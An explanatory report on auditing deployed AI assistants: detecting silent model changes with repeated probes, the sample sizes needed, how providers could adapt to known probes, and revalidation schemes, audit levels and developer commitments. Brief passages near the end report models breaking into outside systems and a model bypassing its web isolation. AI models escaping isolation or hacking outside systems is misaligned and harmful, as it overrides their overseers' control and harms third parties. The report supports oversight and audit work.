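An assessor who cannot rely on labels or notices can look for changes directly. During the assessment, they send a fixed set of messages, called probes, several times each and keep the replies as a baseline. Later, they send the same probes with the same settings and compare the two sets of replies.

The old and new replies will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because its wording is partly random. The assessor therefore has to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples come from the same source. One method is to measure the difference between the old and new replies, then pool them, split them at random into two groups and measure again. Repeating the random split 1,000 times shows how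 large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If only 10 of the splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, p is about 0.01.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their approach to 31 endpoints that served Meta's openly available Llama models. Meta had published the weights, which gave the researchers a trustworthy baseline, and replies from 11 of the endpoints differed from it. The pharmacy chain has no such baseline for a closed model and can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones.

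The assessor also has to set a false-alarm limit. With a limit of 5%, one comparison in 20 will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single check, but a daily check would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A limit of one in 1,000 would reduce this to about one every three years, but would miss more small changes. To test whether the limit works in practice, the assessor can compare two batches from the same system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that 2 of 40 such comparisons on one set of questions gave a false alarm, which matches the 5% that the method allows.

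Frequent checks are affordable when the probes are tiny. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the difference passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

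For the majority of endpoints, which do not return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. A slight change to the model's weights can then make one of the words appear every time. Three identical replies to one prompt are not enough to establish such a change, because two equally likely words would produce them a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found such changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

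Probes like these detect that something has changed but not whether the change matters to a customer. New server hardware might trigger a probe without affecting the answers to dosage questions. The developer could also weaken a filter that acts only on medical messages, and the reply to "x" would stay the same. The pharmacy chain could run a probe every day and repeat its dosage test whenever the probe detects a change, but it would still need to run the dosage test at regular intervals in case the probe misses something.

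### Telling a 2% failure rate from 4%

Detecting a change in the dosage failure rate takes far more messages. Suppose the assistant gave a dose in 2% of tests in March, and the chain wants to know if the rate has doubled to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power).

If the assessor runs n independent tests on each version, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

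√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / n] = √(0.058 / n)

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. To keep false alarms to 5%, the assessor raises an alarm only when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. The true difference is 0.02, so

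0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.058 / n)

n = 2.8² × 0.058 / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The assessor needs about 1,140 tests in March and another 1,140 in September. At the pace Wang and colleagues used on public chat websites, each round would take about 23 hours. With only 300 tests per round, the chance of detecting the doubling would be about 30%. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Change in the failure rate | Tests needed per version |
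| --- | --- |
| From 2% to 3% | about 3,820 |
| From 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| From 2% to 6% | about 375 |
| From 2% to 10% | about 135 |

Suppose the assessor finds 23 failures in March and 41 in September, out of 1,140 tests each time. The observed failure rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.6% (p is about 0.02), which triggers the alarm. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate has probably risen but may not have doubled. With 27 failures in September, there would be no alarm, yet the true rate could still have risen by up to 1.6 points. The report should give that upper limit instead of saying that nothing changed.

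Small sets of questions can miss surprisingly large changes. For the 35 harmful requests in *A Calibrated Instrument*, the smallest change in refusal rate that the test could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points.

Scoring errors matter less here than in a single test. A scoring model that wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as failures will do so in both rounds, so most of the error cancels out in the comparison. But the scoring model must stay the same too. If the assessor rents it under an alias, an apparent change in the assistant may be a change in the scorer. An assessor who keeps the March replies can check for this by scoring them again in September.

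Settings also affect probe results, especially how much written reasoning the model does before it answers. In one experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument*, the researcher further trained a small open model on 6,000 medical answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful. The resulting model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned first and on 42% with reasoning switched off. The researcher caused this drift deliberately, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Still, operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the assessor should run the probes both ways and record the setting each time.

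### When the provider knows the probes

A developer that knows the probes can change the system but preserve its old answers to those probes. Suppose the developer had the assessor's dosage questions and trained its next version to decline them. The assessor would still get a dose 2% of the time, while customers got one 4% of the time. More repetitions would not help, because the assessor would still be testing only the questions that the developer had prepared for. This can also happen by accident if the questions are public, because they may end up in the training data, and the new version will then do better on them than on other questions.

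The provider may also treat suspicious-looking requests differently, or use a different model for only some of the traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for probes that look like ordinary users' messages. Suppose the developer sends a fifth of requests to a cheaper model that gives a dose 12% of the time, and the rest to the original model, which does so 2% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. A test with 1,140 questions would probably detect the rise from 2% to 4%, but a test with ten would have an 11% chance of never reaching the cheaper model.

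The one-letter probe is easy to recognise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could keep its answers to the probe consistent while changing everything else, though they think the risk to its reputation would deter this. Providers can also block such probes without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 models through the intermediary OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, so one-token probes stopped working there.

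Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set, which the assessor changes over time. If only the private probes show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. But the assessor has to send the private probes once to get a baseline, and the provider sees every message it receives. The private probes therefore stay secret only if the provider does not recognise them among ordinary requests.

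The pharmacy chain is well placed to do this because it can send its probes through the same gateway as thousands of real customers' messages. If the assessor also draws 1,140 new dosage questions at random from the same large pool each time, the developer cannot prepare for them individually, and the calculation above still applies. The chain should check its contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in ways that might cover benchmarking.

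Most changes behind a model name are probably routine maintenance that nobody is trying to hide. Repeated probing will detect these if the change is large enough and the assessor sends enough messages. It can't prove that the model is unchanged, and a developer determined to hide a change could still succeed. Ruling that out would take attestation, which needs the developer's cooperation.

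## Which changes end an assessment's validity

A hash or a probe can show that the pharmacy assistant has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the March findings hold. Suppose the chain changes something every week and a full assessment takes a month. If every change invalidated the assessment, the findings would be void before the assessor had written them up. If no change did, the chain could still show its insurer the March report next spring, after adding a new model and a telephone line that the assessor never examined.

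### The R-BED register

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes deciding separately for each piece of evidence whether a change ends its validity. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is a framework for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system. Its register records, for each piece of evidence, the claim it supports, the configuration tested, an owner, a review date and sometimes an expiry date. The register also lists the components the evidence depends on and grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the operator grades the change as a patch, minor or major and looks up the effect on the evidence.

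| Size of the change | Effect if the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If a retest is required, the operator can't use the evidence for new decisions until it has repeated the test, and can rely on it for an existing permission only until a stated deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, it no longer supports its claim, and the claim becomes unresolved. Changing a component that isn't listed as a dependency has no effect on the evidence. An operator can't exploit this rule by leaving the list empty, because evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

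The next table applies this to three changes and four findings about the pharmacy assistant. The greeting is part of the system prompt, so rewording it counts as a patch to that component. The new threshold is a minor change to the filters, and the new model is a major change.

| Finding | Dependencies | Reworded greeting | Threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
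| The assistant gave a dose in 2% of tests | Critical: model, system prompt, filters | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| The chain handled 65% of planted cases correctly | Critical: filters, escalation procedure. Peripheral: model | No effect | Retest | Review |
| Pharmacists opened most past alerts in time | Critical: escalation procedure. Relevant: filters | No effect | Review | No effect |
| No message can make the assistant place an order | Critical: tools | No effect | No effect | No effect |

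All three changes would alter the hash of the configuration record, but they call for very different amounts of work. After the greeting change, somebody reads the new prompt and confirms that the rule against dosage advice is still there. After the threshold change, the chain could keep the assistant running until the deadline, but couldn't cite the March test to justify extending it to the telephone. The change of model leaves the dosage claim without support, and whoever approved the assistant has to decide whether it stays online. The finding about orders still holds after all three changes, because the assistant has no ordering function for any model to use.

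The grades depend on judgment. Even moving a threshold by 0.05 is a major change for customers if a third of all dosage questions score between 0.80 and 0.85. The chain could check its logs for this before changing anything.

Grading the dependencies is no easier. Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate check on the server is supposed to block large refunds whatever the model does. Yet the example lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence for that check, so a new model invalidates the evidence. If the check really works as intended, a new model should matter much less. These dependencies are only illustrative, but a real operator would also have to choose a grade and would have a reason to pick the one that avoids a retest. It is safer for the external assessor to set the dependencies in March, before anyone knows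 which changes are coming.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework empirically and describes the table as a default for organisations to adjust. The table applies only to changes that somebody records. If the developer replaces the model behind an unchanged name, nobody at the chain will record a change, so the evidence also needs an expiry date. The framework's default is to renew permission to operate at least every 90 days where the possible harm is serious and the controls or evidence are weak, and at least once a year in other cases.

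### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lose their status when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system. It would also specify which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it.

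The proposal is meant for AI developers, but the pharmacy chain could use it too. The chain's certificate might require a particular dated model, an input threshold no higher than 0.80, and a gateway that handles every customer message. When the digital team raised the threshold on 2 June, software could have marked the certificate as under review the same day, and the insurer would not have had to wait for the assessor's visit in July.

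Brundage and colleagues would check each aspect of a system and its developer as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, and hold extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover configuration and behaviour, which can change any day. At the pharmacy chain, that might mean interviewing staff about their responsibilities every spring, holding a review whenever the developer retires a model, and checking the filter settings every night.

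Other industries have similar rules. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may update their systems far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification.

Automatic lapsing can also discourage improvements. Adding the missing overdose alert would make customers safer, but it would change both the filters and the escalation procedure, and so could suspend the certificate. A chain that needs the certificate for its insurance might put off the repair. The assessor can reduce this problem by writing conditions as limits in one direction. For example, requiring a threshold "no higher than 0.80" leaves the chain free to lower it. But a lower threshold produces more alerts, and pharmacists may then take longer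 to open the serious ones.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a legal test instead. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after any such change.

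*Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Its wording is broader than the definition's because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance. A provider often can't tell whether an update has made a hiring tool less accurate without testing it again, so under the definition the provider may need new test results to find out whether a new assessment is required.

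Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, a new assessment is probably due. The need for one is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor provides, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. In the second case, however, R-BED's table would treat a major model change as grounds for discarding any evidence that depends critically on the model.

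Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines, still in preparation when he wrote in June 2026, to list changes that count and changes that do not. He also warns that too broad a reading would deter companies from improving their systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. Those companies would benefit from a narrow reading, but the pharmacy's overdose alert shows that his concern is real.

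The allowance for planned changes offers a way to avoid this problem. The vendor of a hiring tool could state in its first assessment that it will retrain the tool every quarter on the past year's applications, and set limits on how far its results may shift. Changes outside those limits could still require a new assessment. Article 43 specifically exempts such planned changes for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider has determined them in advance and documented them.

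As Schnurr points out, this lets providers choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A vague plan could cover almost any later version without anyone having tested it, so a good plan includes evidence for the whole range it permits. For example, if the pharmacy's assessor tested the input filter at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 in March and approved that range, the June change would need no new test of the filter.

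The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It kept the requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals published on EUR-Lex, a single unit sold before the date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 therefore has a reason to keep the design unchanged, even if a better version is ready. The exemption is more limited for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, because the providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030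 even if the design stays the same.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City sets a time limit on bias audits. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes employers responsible for ensuring that the audit took place.

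The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an independent auditor must assess whether the tool disadvantages people because of their race, ethnicity or sex. The employer then posts a summary of the results and the tool's "distribution date". An applicant can learn little from that date about which version the auditor tested. If the vendor replaces the model a week after the audit, the audit will still be less than a year old for another 51 weeks.

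A yearly rule avoids arguments about whether a change is substantial, because an applicant can tell from the audit's date whether it has expired. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, so using a tool for 30 days after its audit expired could cost up to $45,000 for a single continuing violation.

### Who would notice an undeclared change

| Scheme | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | Who would notice an undeclared change |
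| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-BED | A recorded change to a listed component, or an expiry date | The operator, using the register | Possibly nobody until the next review |
| Lapsing certificate | A failed condition, a major event or a scheduled review | The auditor | Monitoring software, for the components it covers |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | A substantial modification | The provider | A national authority, if it investigates |
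| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | A substantial modification | An outside certification body | That body, at its periodic audits |
| New York City | A year since the last audit | The date settles it | The next auditor, up to a year later |

Under the European rules for hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself and judges whether its own changes are substantial. Some biometric systems, such as certain face-recognition tools, need an outside certification body. Under Annex VII of the Act, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, and it may run its own tests during periodic audits.

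A vendor may not know what its customers have changed. If the retailer in Schnurr's example makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider, with a provider's duties. But Schnurr finds no direct duty to tell the original vendor, so the vendor could go on describing the tool as it was before the modification.

New York's experience suggests that even a simple rule needs somebody to check compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. Among 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The city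 has agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations. A new model inside a hiring tool would be harder to spot than a missing audit, because the employer's website could stay the same.

### Fixed dates or triggers

With yearly audits, a change made at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. Quarterly tests, which the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents requires, cut that to about six weeks. A review triggered by the change itself can start the same day, but only if somebody declares the change or software detects it.

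Reassessing on fixed dates catches changes that would not trigger a reassessment. The night shift may have begun closing alerts unread, or customers may have started asking about a new weight-loss drug that the tests didn't cover, and neither involves a change to a setting. The developer may also have altered the model without saying so, as Facchini's repeated audit suggests can happen.

A company that knows the date of its next assessment can fix its settings the week before, so the assessor can also check the configuration on unannounced days between assessments. For the pharmacy chain, it would be sensible to reassess when changes to the model, filters, tools or routes trigger it, and also to let the dosage test expire after three months. Findings about who is responsible for what could last a year, unless the chain reorganises.

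### Many small changes

Suppose the digital team raises the input threshold by 0.01 every month, starting from 0.80. Each step is a patch, and each reviewer sees only a small change from the month before. At the third step, the filter stops blocking a message that scores 0.83. At the eleventh, the threshold reaches 0.91, and the filter no longer blocks the parent's question about a child's dose.

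Testing every step helps little if the tester compares each version only with the one before. Suppose ten steps each raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 4%. With 1,140 tests per version, the first step has about a 6% chance of triggering an alarm, barely above the 5% expected if nothing had changed. The tester would need about 80,000 tests per version for an 80% chance of detecting that step. Comparing the tenth version with the one from March gives the same 80% chance with only 1,140 tests of each. Similarly, the reviewer of a settings change should check how far the threshold has moved from 0.80, not from last month's value.

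R-BED does not model how small changes accumulate. Srivastava says that organisations should set their own limit on accumulated changes. Schnurr suggests that EU regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though he would weigh this against the extra work for companies. An earlier draft of the Act, kept by Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", whereas the final definition refers only to "a change". But the final definition also refers to the initial conformity assessment, which gives regulators grounds to compare the current system with the original one.

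For a numerical setting, the assessor can write the limit as a range, such as 0.78 to 0.82, and require a retest as soon as the setting leaves it. The combined effect of edits to a system prompt is harder to measure. The chain could retest after every ten edits. This is crude, because ten spelling corrections would count as much as ten new instructions, but it would keep a long series of edits from going untested.

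A small change to one system can also affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI tool rates patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's tool uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its tool to be more accurate for elderly patients. Some patients may now get a lower rating and therefore looser alarm limits, although the second tool hasn't changed. Each vendor could reasonably conclude that it has made no substantial modification. The hospital can catch this by recording that the evidence about the second tool depends on the first, and retesting the two together.

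Standards can also slip across retests if each one only checks that the assistant is about as good as last time. R-BED avoids this for failure rates by requiring the operator to set a maximum before testing, and accepting the claim only if the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than that maximum. Suppose the pharmacy chain sets its maximum at 4%. With 23 failures in 1,140 tests in March, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.0%, so the assistant passes. If there are 41 failures in September, the upper end rises to 4.8% and the assistant fails, even if each change since March was small.

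## Combining both kinds of evidence in one assessment report

If the pharmacy chain orders a design review from one firm and a behavioural test from another, one report might describe a contradiction in the system prompt and the other might list failed replies. Someone at the chain would then have to work out whether the contradiction caused the failures. An assessor who does both jobs can answer that question before writing the report, and can use the design documents to choose the tests.

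### How each kind of evidence directs the other

Suppose the assessor reads the chain's files in the first week of March and finds two faults. The ninth paragraph of the system prompt tells the assistant to answer from the leaflet despite the rule against dosage advice, and the three-second setting lets messages bypass the gateway. The assessor can't tell from the files alone how often either fault affects a customer.

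The tester therefore writes 60 questions about leaflets, and the assistant names a dose in reply to 11 of them (18%). The tester also slows the gateway on a private copy of the system and sends 40 messages, all of which reach the model without being filtered. A random sample from the logs would have included few questions about leaflets and probably no messages sent while the gateway was slow. The chain deletes the ninth paragraph and makes the website show the fixed text when the gateway is slow. When the tester repeats both tests, the assistant names a dose in one of 60 replies and no message bypasses the filters. The assessor then computes H1 for the corrected system and signs it on 14 March.

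Test failures can also give the assessor reason to reread the documents. The tester next sends 1,140 dosage questions from the logs, and the assistant gives a dose in 23 replies (2.0%). Of those 23, 14 concern liquid medicines, mostly for children, although only 57 of the 1,140 questions do. The failure rate is 25% for liquids and 0.8% for everything else. The gateway's log contains an output-filter score below the threshold for all 14 replies, so the filter was running but failed to catch them. The assessor rereads the filter's settings and finds that its written definition of a dose covers tablets, capsules and milligrams but not millilitres or spoonfuls. The assessor had read that definition two weeks earlier without noticing the omission.

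A tester who had only investigated the faults in the documents would have missed the problem with liquids. The tester should therefore draw the random sample before reading the review, much as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each worked alone before discussing their findings.

The report should also present the random and targeted results separately. Adding the 11 failures in 60 leaflet questions to the 23 in 1,140 would give 34 in 1,200, or 2.8%, a rate that applies neither to leaflet questions nor to ordinary customers' questions. The first 60 questions were also put to a system that the chain has since changed.

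Sometimes the documents and the tests conflict. If the settings file sets the input filter to block every message scoring above 0.80, but a message that scored 0.91 reached the model, the assessor should trust the test result and find out why the file is wrong. But a design fault that the test never triggered, such as the three-second setting, is still a fault even if the test found no problems.

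### A model statement of findings

The assessor's statement for the pharmacy chain could then look like this, with invented figures throughout.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | (1) The assistant does not tell an individual customer how much of a medicine to take. (2) A pharmacist sees every blocked request within ten minutes. |
| Configuration | H1, signed on 14 March, with its eight component hashes. Input threshold 0.80. |
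| What the assessor read, 2 to 13 March | The system prompt, the settings of both filters, the website's configuration file, the alert procedure, the rota and the contract with the developer. The chain's staff exported the files. |
| What the assessor tested, 16 to 27 March | 1,140 typed questions in English, a random sample from three months of logs, each in a new conversation. 1,000 went to a private copy and 140 to the live website. |
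| What the assessor sampled | 40 alerts from the past year, some of them from before H1. |
| Findings from reading | No rule, filter or alert covers a customer who mentions an overdose without asking about a dose. The output filter's definition of a dose omits millilitres and spoonfuls. |
| Findings from testing | The assistant gave a dose in 23 replies (2.0%, 95% interval 1.3% to 3.0%). 14 of the 23 concerned liquid medicines. |
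| Findings from records | Pharmacists opened 36 of the 40 alerts within ten minutes. |
| Conclusion | The evidence contradicts both claims as worded. It supports a narrower claim, that the assistant gives a dose in reply to fewer than 4% of typed English dosage questions on the website. |
| Not examined | The rented model's training and internals, the assistant in the loyalty-card app, other languages, deliberate attempts to defeat the guardrails, and the response to a live emergency. |
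| Expiry | The test result lapses on 27 June, or earlier if the chain changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. |
| Relationships | The chain paid a fixed fee, agreed before the work began. The assessor has no other business with the chain, the developer or the filters' supplier. The chain corrected two factual errors in a draft and had no veto. |

Four late alerts contradict the second claim because it contains the word "every". A financial auditor might accept occasional lateness in a control that works overall, so the chain could reword the claim or put a second pharmacist on the rota.

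The statement records who exported the files because a reader has to trust those people. A more cautious assessor would watch the export or do it themselves.

The chain's marketing department will want to quote the conclusion and leave out the list of what the assessor did not examine. The assessor can prevent this with a contract clause that lets the chain quote the conclusion only with a link to the whole statement. Some detail can reasonably stay private. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outside readers a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators. The public version of this report could leave out the filter's exact definition of a dose, since people could use it to work out which replies the filter will miss.

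### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of the statement still has to take some things on trust, such as whether the exported files match those on the server. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much of this trust it requires. The grade describes confidence in the findings, so a high-level audit could conclude that a company is unsafe.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What readers still have to trust | Status in January 2026 |
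| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company tells the auditors | The peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
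| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that matters | The auditors, but no longer the company's honesty on important points | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 corresponds roughly to the pilots that METR and Apollo Research had run with developers by early 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best. Since some developers have already allowed this level of assessment, others would struggle to argue that it is impossible.

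They recommend AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art, partly to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the company's own tests. An audit of its released products could have found every filter working and missed the open internet connection in those tests.

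An AAL-4 audit is much harder because the auditors have to establish that nothing important is missing from what they have seen. An attested test can tie a result to one model, but it can't prove that the company didn't leave another model off the list. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots for the upper two levels.

Since January, METR's staff at Anthropic have gained much wider access than the early pilots allowed. Whether that amounts to AAL-2 depends on both what they can access and how much of the company they examine.

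The proposal's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if auditing became routine. But few people outside such organisations have enough experience to write such a proposal.

### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the accountants

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) already sells both kinds of evidence together. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, pairs an auditor's review of code, settings and logs with adversarial tests. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents, with the agent's behaviour tested at least quarterly. Fieldguide, a software company whose agents work on audits, already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate for its AI management system, but neither involves testing how an agent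 behaves when someone tries to mislead it.

Scenarios based on past incidents work well for checking whether an agent repeats a known mistake. They are less likely to expose a fault specific to one company, such as the missing millilitres at the pharmacy chain, unless someone also reads that company's settings and writes tests based on them.

In October 2026 AIUC and the accountants' body, the AICPA, announced a joint offering that adds a SOC 2 examination to AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations describe their own offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

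A Type 2 report usually covers a year, while each quarterly test covers only a few days. If the pharmacy chain replaced its output filter on 1 July, the March and June tests would cover the old filter and the September and December tests the new one. A sample of 40 alerts from the whole year would include some from before the change and some from after it.

The report would therefore have to split the sample at the date of the change, leaving perhaps 20 alerts on each side. If two of the 20 alerts after the change were late, the 95% interval for the share of late alerts would run from about 3% to 30%. The accountants would need a larger sample to say much about the new filter.

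AIUC also has several roles in its own scheme. It publishes the standard, which Schellman says it developed with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that several AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives contributed. AIUC also accredits the auditors who apply the standard, and it describes its business as certification, auditing and insurance. These jobs are divided more widely under ISO 42001, where accredited bodies that did not write the standard issue the certificates.

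AIUC has a reason to keep the standard achievable, because a standard that most customers fail would attract few of them. Auditors depend on AIUC for accreditation, so they could be reluctant to report gaps in the standard. Some of AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, whose models run many of the agents that companies might want to certify. A past job is a weaker conflict of interest than a current contract, but the certificate for an agent built on Claude should still disclose it.

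AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to look hard for faults before it sells a policy, because an insurer that certifies a careless agent may have to pay for the damage. This incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers and that AIUC bears itself. For example, the insurer would pay nothing if the pharmacy assistant gave a customer the wrong dose and she recovered without complaining.

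A buyer should also ask who ran the adversarial tests. A result from a company's own engineers would be weaker evidence than one from an outside laboratory, even if both used the same scenarios. The SOC 2 examination follows the AICPA's long-established professional standards, but a buyer can't assume they bind whoever runs the quarterly tests. The AICPA isn't neutral, since its members would earn fees from the new work.

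### What developers have agreed to

Until recently, most developers had made few written commitments to independent checking. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

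The scores measure what the companies wrote, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The comparison is also severe, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best commitment on each point from among the twelve would have scored 54%. Their findings also suggest that outsiders would have trouble checking compliance, because many frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to establish that a company broke a commitment.

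The wording of developers' frameworks matters more under California's SB-53, which requires large developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. The commitments therefore have legal force, but companies also have a reason to keep them vague.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about who should check whom. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

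| Layer | What companies should do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and prevent them from accessing systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
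| Board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

The third layer is the most relevant to this report. A review of documents shouldn't be enough to satisfy it, because an assessor can't establish from a control's design alone that it is "working". But the phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose either an auditor, who might sample records of past alerts, or an evaluator, who might spend a month trying to get past the filters. Either could sign off on the same commitment, although a good assessment would include both kinds of work. The third layer also leaves open whether controls that work are adequate for the risk.

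The text, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. These are reasonable priorities for the most capable models, but a company could concentrate on them and commission no outside check of, for example, its alerts to the parents of teenagers in distress.

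Recent incidents explain why the companies accepted outside checks. Deutscher points out that leading developers already had controls like those in the first layer, but these did not always work. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An internal team may not be enough either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord addresses that problem through the board committee, which would receive the outside assessor's report directly.

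Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, so companies do not have to comply with the commitments. It is easy to verify whether a company has hired an outside auditor, but the public will learn much less if only the board sees the auditor's report.

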